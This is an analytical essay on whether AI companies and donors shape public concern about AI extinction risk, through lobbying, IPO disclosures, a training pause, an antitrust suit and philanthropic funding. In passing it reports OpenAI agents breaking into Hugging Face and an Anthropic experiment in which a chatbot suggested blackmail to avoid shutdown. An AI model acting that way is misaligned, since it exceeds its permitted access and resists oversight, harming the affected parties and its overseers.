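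### Opposing laws for other reasons

Most of what Andreessen Horowitz has told policymakers doesn't depend on doubting extinction risk. In an August 2024 letter to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, the firm objected that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology. The firm's cofounder Ben Horowitz called part of President Biden's executive order on AI "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). He was particularly unhappy about its treatment of open-source models.

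These arguments serve the interests of a firm that invests in startups, but they could also be correct. A law that only the largest companies can afford to follow would hurt their smaller competitors whether or not AI is dangerous. Treating every opponent of a bill as a merchant of doubt would make it impossible to criticize a bad bill.

Casado often combines the two kinds of argument. After the California bill failed, he said he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). Four days later, the magazine that published Brice's report ran an article by Casado urging governments to base AI policy "on evidence, not existential angst". He was speaking for himself and his firm, so the article isn't an example of amplification.

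Skeptics can also reach policymakers without a company's help. Ng (2023) complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which he submitted to the same forum as Casado. The senators who hosted the forum gave him that platform. A company that later quotes such a statement may bring the view extra attention, but quoting a famous skeptic once is normal advocacy.

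There is even less evidence that companies pay researchers to spread doubt about extinction. Meta employed LeCun for years, which made him more prominent, but he was also one of the best neural network researchers. Google employed Hinton, who later warned about extinction risk. A company that wants to build good AI will hire people like them whatever they think about extinction, and may get a well-known skeptic or critic as a side effect.

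### What nobody has found

No published internal document shows an AI company planning to promote doubt about extinction risk, whereas the tobacco companies' files contained plans to promote doubt about the harms of smoking. Similar evidence from an AI company might be a budget for recruiting skeptical professors, or notes from a meeting about which studies to publicize. A private risk estimate far above what an executive says in public would also be important, but as evidence of dishonesty rather than of a campaign.

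The absence of such documents is weak evidence so far, since most AI companies have been working on superintelligence for much less time than the tobacco files took to leak. Companies have also had years to learn from the tobacco industry's mistakes, so a careful executive today would probably not write "doubt is our product" in an email.

Internal records from companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would be better evidence about manufactured doubt than records from Anthropic or OpenAI. Leaders of the first group have played down the danger, and their private opinions are mostly unknown. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have already said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so finding the same fear in their private messages would prove little.

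## Do AI companies gain from warning of extinction?

The heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that their products could be catastrophic, whereas cigarette makers insisted that theirs were safe. Even the nuclear industry has always played down the danger of its reactors, as Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. If the warnings do serve the AI companies, the tobacco strategy of denying harm can't explain how.

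Critics have suggested three ways AI companies might gain from warning of extinction. The warnings may advertise how powerful the product is, distract people from harm that AI is already doing, or frighten governments into writing rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow. Alexander rejects all three and considers the last the most popular. Each explanation predicts different behavior, so evidence against one can leave the others unrefuted.

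In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying to capture AI regulation. That month Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Both men had a stake in open-source AI, since LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away, and Ng invested in startups that could build on such models.

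### Does danger advertise the product?

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction help sell AI to investors. AI is extremely expensive to build, he says, and investors will keep funding it only if they expect an enormous return, so its makers have to present it as the most powerful technology in history. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The technology critic Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks that stories about rogue AI bring companies press coverage and impress investors. Richard Seymour makes much the same argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

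Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't use this pitch on ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. His examples show AI organizing a book club and writing a child's fan letter. If warning of danger helps companies sell AI, it presumably works on investors.

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 offers a way to test whether AI companies gain from warning of extinction. In the prospectus it filed in October, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary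 risks*).

Companies list risks in a prospectus mainly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, even if the list looks like an advertisement for danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the filing closely and finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly. He concludes that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, also complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. If Anthropic's executives believed that fear of extinction sold shares, it is odd that they said so little about it in the document that investors were most likely to study. However, investors had already heard the warnings in September.

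The warnings didn't prevent the sale, which went ahead in November, but it's much harder to say whether they helped it. Anthropic was growing fast and, by Mowshowitz's account, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Those results would have attracted investors even if the company had never mentioned extinction.

Other technology companies have raised plenty of money without warning of extinction. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in December 2024, reviewed statements by the heads of the most valuable technology companies and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Nvidia's value grew by 701 percent in the two years after ChatGPT came out, under a chief executive who compared AI to a microwave oven.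 If warning of extinction were an especially good way to raise money, more executives would probably do it. But a young, unprofitable company may need a more dramatic story than Nvidia does, so this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that some AI companies use the warnings to attract investment.

The warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who told the public for years that AI could replace them or worse, and who now seem baffled that people believed it. A government might also believe the warnings and restrict a company's products. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Whatever prompted these restrictions, they show how much a company could lose if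 officials decide that its product is unsafe.

The best evidence of a commercial benefit concerns recruitment and comes from Amodei himself. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He describes this as a way of pushing competitors to be safer, and it may well be, but a reputation for taking the danger seriously also helps Anthropic recruit scarce staff. That reputation would be hard to build without talking about the danger. This benefit is more modest than the one Serazio and Marx have in mind, since it depends on seeming careful rather than powerful.

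Coxon's testimony also counts against the charge that the warnings are advertising. In the post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press "to sound sensible", whereas someone using those fears to sell a product would play them up. But this is one former employee's impression, and outsiders can't check it.

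### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies are distracting people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Kayser-Bril, who makes a similar charge, says that until a few years ago governments writing about AI's risks meant proven ones such as discrimination, and that neither an American document from 2016 nor a European one from 2021 mentioned the collapse of society. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May 2023 extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the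 United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the act.

He thinks executives noticed how well the story of existential risk worked and kept telling it. He considers a secret agreement among them unlikely. As a precedent, he cites Musk's hyperloop, a proposed system of high-speed capsules, which he says Musk promoted in 2013 to stop plans for a fast train in California.

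Another explanation fits the dates at least as well as the distraction charge does. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the European document and the speech. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT probably increased both investment in AI and worry about where it was heading, so the worry need not have caused the investment. The AI Act also fits the charge poorly. It kept its rules on present harms such as deepfakes when it became law in 2024. It also gained rules for general-purpose models that the 2021 draft had lacked, so the companies that warned of extinction faced more regulation than the draft had proposed for them.

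Kayser-Bril also finds it suspicious that none of the executives who signed the call for a moratorium observed it. They had asked all laboratories to stop together, and a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors without bringing about the moratorium. This defense is weaker for Musk, who launched a new AI company four months later.

Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of the distraction charge in an experiment. They exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI and then measured their concerns. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. At least over the length of an experiment, worrying more about one evidently doesn't make people worry less about the other.

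Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, though. A legislative committee that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on discrimination by hiring software, even if its members care about both. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the same review cites, argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented social and environmental harms in this way. Testing that would require counting hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after the warnings became prominent. The 2026 midterm elections give some reason to doubt a large effect, since voters were angry about data centers two months after the most publicized extinction warning so far.

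Companies can also suppress talk of present harms more directly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* takes as a sign that the company wanted to limit discussion of every kind of harm. If OpenAI had been using extinction as a distraction, it would presumably have been glad for former employees to talk about that risk.

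### What have the companies lobbied for?

Fixed compliance costs illustrate how regulatory capture could favor large AI companies. Suppose a law requires safety audits that cost $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue on them, while a startup with $10 million in revenue could not comply. A law against releasing the most powerful models openly would help the large companies even more, because it would remove a free competitor. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands, which could happen even if nobody intended it.

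Companies often opposed such laws when legislators proposed them, which is evidence against the theory that they warned of extinction to get the laws passed. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes an essay that accuses OpenAI of lobbying for lighter regulation while publicly asking for more. The clearest case is California's SB 1047, the first serious attempt to act on the 2023 extinction statement. The bill would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for certain harms, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the statement, helped draft it. Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the statement, but Obsolete reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed.

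This record is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of capture, in which companies want strict rules because those rules hurt their competitors. It fits a company that wants credit for taking the danger seriously but doesn't want outside control, and it also fits one that wants regulation, but only rules it has helped to write. Outsiders can't easily learn from lobbyists which of these they are working for, so what a company asks for is more useful evidence.

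Amodei's unusually specific November 2026 essay asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, and resident evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and to let the government block dangerous models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further requests that matter more for the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the law. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a single national law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits in return for compliance.

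His requests are still only partly a sacrifice. Anthropic has begun working with resident evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden its competitors more than it would burden Anthropic. An essay also costs much less than lobbying. A better test will come when Congress drafts a bill and Anthropic has to say which parts it would give up. But on the evidence so far, the accusation of regulatory capture fits Anthropic's conduct only in part, and OpenAI's and Google's badly.

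### Who gains from a slowdown?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, pointed to a subtler form of self-interest after Amodei first called for slower development in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic was winning the race at the time, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

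A leading AI company can gain a good deal from a collective slowdown. Suppose it is three months ahead of its closest competitor. If everyone slows down equally, it stays ahead and has longer to sell its best model before anyone matches it. If it alone stops for six weeks, it loses almost half its lead. A leader's support for a collective slowdown is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and slowing down alone would be much stronger.

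Companies behind the leader also backed the idea. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favorably on the day Amodei published, and Parekh also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Self-interest is a weak explanation for these responses because it would have fitted almost any set of them. A critic can say that a leader wants to keep its lead, a follower wants time to catch up, and a chipmaker wants to sell chips.

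Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get worse products for their money as a result. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law even if they have a good reason. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for a waiver.

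The plaintiffs do not dispute the fear of extinction. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs would accept a company's decision to slow down on its own and object only to "collective restraint". They trace the alleged agreement to the statement that employees of several laboratories signed in July.

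These are allegations, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something, which a day of friendly public replies may not prove. The lawsuit is still relevant to the companies' motives. They would have avoided it by staying silent, and a company that only wanted publicity could have warned of extinction without proposing to act on it with its competitors. On the other hand, if the plaintiffs are right about the economics, a slowdown would let the companies spend less on improving their products while charging the same price.

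### How much did the training delay cost?

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay made Anthropic the kind of company the plaintiffs say they would accept. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

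A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland and his colleagues want a much stronger slowdown, which might incline them to find this one inadequate, but they praised other parts of the plan.

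Two or three days is an estimate of the time the public gains, not the money Anthropic loses, but the two are related. If researchers can spend the six weeks improving the next training run, the company loses much less than six weeks of its lead, and the delay is a weaker sign of sincerity. Amodei's other measures may have cost more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Anthropic has also paused model launches, which means giving up sales. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work.

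Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has therefore accepted, on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants for the whole industry. This is consistent with an honest company that fears losing to less careful competitors, and also with one that mainly wants to restrain them.

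The timing also fits both readings. Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Within weeks, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, so it showed more caution than it had promised investors. A cynic could answer that it waited until it had sold the shares.

### Can a warning be both sincere and useful?

Alexander thinks a corporate plot to spread fear would be "incredibly dumb". The backlash, the lawsuit and the demands for regulation all support his view. LeCun and Trump, who agree with him on little else in this dispute, have also doubted that such warnings help the companies. Alexander adds that Amodei was worried about superintelligence before he had a company to promote. Alexander would have the better argument if the warnings had to be either sincere or a deliberate plot.

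Most of the recent critics, however, don't allege a plot, so showing that Amodei is sincere doesn't answer them. Serazio says that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising" and that it helps to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. Ball thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it themselves. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls an early warning "a form of bluffing" by people who were essentially saying "hold me back!", but he also says, "They mean well. Most of them."

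Reporters quote the heads and employees of AI companies because these people build the technology. Their high estimates of the risk of extinction can amplify the concern by making researchers as a whole look more worried than they are. But the companies didn't invent the concern, which the surveys also found among academics.

Sincere fear can also be a reason to build the technology faster. Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before releasing it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that in practice this is the same as an openly aggressive race for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys.

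Amodei admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over safety but "also accelerates the field". According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan was to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its competitors if it failed. A month later Amodei asked legislators for a speed limit on that process. Someone who fears the technology, and equally fears that a less careful company will build it first, could consistently do both. The same fear is a reason for Anthropic to keep building and selling its product, so outsiders can't infer much about its motives from its doing so.

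## Does philanthropic money amplify concern about extinction?

Many people who warn about extinction work for nonprofits rather than AI companies, and a few wealthy donors pay for much of that work. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, and Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum have also given large sums, as did Sam Bankman-Fried until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

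Critics can argue that money amplifies concern rather than doubt without accusing these donors of lying. Suppose a senator hears about extinction from a professor, a think tank, a policy fellow in her own office and a science video. She will probably treat these as four independent warnings. If one donor funded all four because the people behind them were already worried, she has much less evidence than she thinks, even though those people are sincere.

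The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* gives this charge some support. The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, collected the signatures and took them to the press. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has studied these groups for years, reports in Techdirt's *2023* that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of the center's funds. Nobody has shown that Hinton or Bengio signed for money.

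### Is the billion-dollar figure right?

Weiss-Blatt first counted half a billion dollars in grants since 2014, using funders' websites and public donation databases. She left out work on near-term problems such as privacy, fairness and lost jobs. Another summary of the public data reached $883 million. In a post on X, saved in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that neither summary had included $665 million that went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. With that money, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

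FLI's money therefore makes up more than half of the smaller total. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-written wiki, attributes it to a single gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021. The value of such a gift depends on when it is sold, and FLI may not have spent most of the proceeds. The gift is also inconsistent with Weiss-Blatt's earlier claim that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 percent of FLI's funds, because Musk would then have had to give about $6 billion. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the field, puts Musk's gift to the newly founded institute at $10 million.

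The funders' own figures are a better guide. The table combines the totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* with Campos and Schiff's figure for earlier years, the amount Tallinn reports giving, and Buterin's gift.

| Donor | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Up to 2023 | $330 million | AI risk |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and building the field |
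| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and building the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security and building the field |
| Tallinn | 2024 | $51 million | All the grants he funded |
| Buterin | 2021 | $665.8 million | One gift to FLI |

Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropic funder, which has operated under two names, had committed about $850 million by the end of 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion was therefore a fair estimate when it became famous in late 2025, but it is now too low.

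These totals measure the field's funding, not spending on spreading fear. Any count of AI risk grants would probably include the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over that grant. Its critics think it made catastrophe more likely by helping OpenAI speed up AI, while its defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. Coefficient's recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI's progress and publishes data that skeptics can use as easily as anyone else.

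### Did donors buy the public's distrust of AI?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson, who didn't dispute the total, replied that AI has enormous potential but "also poses some unprecedented risks", and that the organization supports nonpartisan work to manage them.

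The poll is weak evidence for Sacks's explanation, because China and the United States differ in much more than the number of AI safety nonprofits. If donors' money had caused the distrust, Americans should also mainly fear what the donors fear. But the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. The finding comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, and is more believable because it was unwelcome to them.

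Weiss-Blatt makes a narrower claim, that the network of groups working on extinction is "top down" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. Weiss-Blatt's own map includes hundreds of separate university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. But she could be right about the money even if these groups don't coordinate. If most of them apply to the same few funders, those funders decide which groups grow, based on their own opinions.

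### What the money pays for

Donors made some research groups possible, including Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organization to analyze what had happened. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and gave it about $36.6 million in November 2025. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

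That is a direct admission that the money changes who gets heard. But a visible organization can also produce evidence. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR. A careful account of the break-in is as useful to a skeptic such as LeCun as it is to Redwood.

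Donors have also paid for research at universities. Tallinn cofounded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Open Philanthropy helped sustain Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose founder, Nick Bostrom, wrote the influential book *Superintelligence*. More recently, Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The money will establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient made the decision 12 days after the first conversation. Because the institute aims to recruit people from outside the field, the grant could change what eminent mathematicians believe as well as draw attention to those already worried.

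Politico reported in 2023 that donor-funded programs had placed policy fellows in government in Washington. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI policy grantmaking at Coefficient and writes online as lukeprog, has confirmed that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, funds fellows from the Horizon program. He adds that they regularly work with Republicans. Congressional offices often need someone who understands AI, so a fellow can be useful to them whatever the donor wants. But a researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* thought constant repetition was leading officials to assume that extinction risk is real, and that Washington had "skipped entirely over" research into whether there is a risk at all.

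Online video is the newest channel. In 2026, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced content creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their work during that time was about AI's effects on society. That topic is broad, so a video about automation at work counts as much as one about catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't say who paid for the fellowship, so it can't be attributed to any of the donors in the table.

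FLI has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The payments didn't necessarily persuade the presenters. Hank Green, whose science channel carried another video that ControlAI sponsored, says he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

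Exaggeration also attracts viewers without donors' help. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one that flopped at first, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

### Do donors pass the tests that companies face?

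Most of the funders publish their grants, which tobacco companies did not do, so Weiss-Blatt could add them up. But a public database doesn't help someone watching a video or listening to a congressional aide. The press that covers this subject has similar ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* examines conflicts of interest among AI safety donors, and Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Transformer discloses this in the article, so readers can at least take it into account.

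The concern also came before the large grants. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. According to Campos and Schiff, it began working on the dangers in 2005, after its staff realized that a superintelligence might cause human extinction. A small group of donors funded it with modest gifts. Open Philanthropy didn't develop its AI risk program until 2016. Muehlhauser writes that since 2010, his own analysis has suggested that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, it will probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He adds that he is less certain once he takes other people's views into account.

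Given this history, selection explains the views of the field's founders better than influence does, but later arrivals are harder to judge. Berger joined the organization to work on global health and was at first somewhat skeptical of its interest in AI. He now thinks its early bets "look quite prescient". He may have changed his mind because AI systems began to do what his colleagues had predicted, or because he had spent a decade among those colleagues and now runs the organization. His interview with Smith is consistent with both explanations.

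Selection alone can have a large effect when one funder is this dominant. Campos and Schiff think it is "difficult to overstate the importance" of Open Philanthropy's money, which paid for students, conferences, fellowships and new organizations. The funder could express its own strategic views through all of them. Campos and Schiff also cite critics who call the field a "near-monoculture". Coefficient itself has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

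Some imbalance would remain even if a neutral agency gave out the money, because people who think extinction is a fantasy rarely make a career of studying it. Grants to the field will therefore go mostly to worried researchers.

The size of the grants can also mislead outsiders, who may assume that the funders of a billion-dollar program think disaster is likely. Berger explained his organization's early interest in AI by calling the danger "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

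### May grantees disagree?

Muehlhauser has tried to correct the impression that people lose grants for criticizing the funder or AI companies. A colleague of his collected examples of the organization's staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies. A reader pointed out that the list included a journalist whose publication the funder had never supported, and Muehlhauser conceded the mistake. Another participant guessed that a group could still lose its Good Ventures funding for publicly criticizing Moskovitz. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures doesn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI policy, but said that other donors had money available for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than funds.

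Grantees can criticize AI companies without disagreeing with their donors, so a better test is whether a grantee could conclude that extinction risk is negligible and still get the next grant. The evidence is mixed. Open Philanthropy paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, and the institute published the result even though the skeptics had barely changed their views. But the skeptics were temporary participants who didn't need the funder to renew their salaries. The Washington researcher who complained about repetition insisted on anonymity to avoid losing funding.

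People in the field do argue with each other, often bitterly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the end of a long alliance between the company and much of the AI safety community. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

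All this makes it hard to believe that donors dictate a single line. But Adler, Coxon and Elmore agree with Anthropic and Coefficient that the danger is real, and differ from them over what to do about it. A field can have fierce internal arguments and still give outsiders the impression that nobody who has studied the question doubts the risk.

### How do the sums compare with industry spending?

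Half a billion dollars over about ten years is roughly $50 million a year, about what the two AI super PAC networks spent on the 2026 primaries alone. Research grants and campaign advertising are different kinds of spending, though people who want to play down the donors' influence often make this comparison.

The largest known election contributions on the concerned side come from a company rather than from philanthropists. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had also given $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates, according to Transformer. Counting this money as philanthropy would make philanthropic donors look more political than they are and the AI industry look less divided than it is.

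FLI's planned publicity spending of $100,000 a month comes to $1.2 million a year, less than Meta's multimillion-dollar campaign for its data centers. Lobbying is harder to compare because companies' reports to the US government give a quarterly total and a list of subjects, but not the amount spent on each subject. The reports therefore don't show how much Google or Microsoft spent on AI rules, let alone on arguments about extinction.

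Donors have the most influence on independent research on extinction risk. AI companies employ many safety researchers but rarely publish what they spend on them, so the donors' share of all safety research is unknown. Outside the companies, Coefficient's budget is probably several times that of any other philanthropic source. The Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* notes that Open Philanthropy and a fund associated with Tallinn have also supported AI Impacts. A skeptic who wanted to study full time why extinction is unlikely would have trouble finding a sponsor of similar size. Technology companies could afford to fund such work on that scale, but no evidence has emerged that they have.

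### Do the donors profit from being believed?

Defenders can point out that the donors' incentives differ from the tobacco industry's. Cigarette makers would have lost customers if they had accepted the science. Moskovitz and Tuna would lose no income if extinction risk turned out to be negligible, and they could give the money to Coefficient's work on global health instead.

This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't rule out amplification. Conviction, more than money, seems to have driven Frederick Seitz's attacks on climate science. Conviction can be harder to correct than greed, because a believer may keep making an argument that a company would drop once it became unprofitable. The donors' employees and grantees also have ordinary interests in the answer. If the danger were negligible, Redwood would have little reason to exist, and its staff would need other jobs.

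Several of the donors have also owned stakes in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. FTX invested $500 million in the company, and after the exchange collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went toward repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025). Tallinn first became worried about superintelligence through his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, according to Fortune (2020). Holden Karnofsky, who developed Open Philanthropy's AI program, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and now works at Anthropic.

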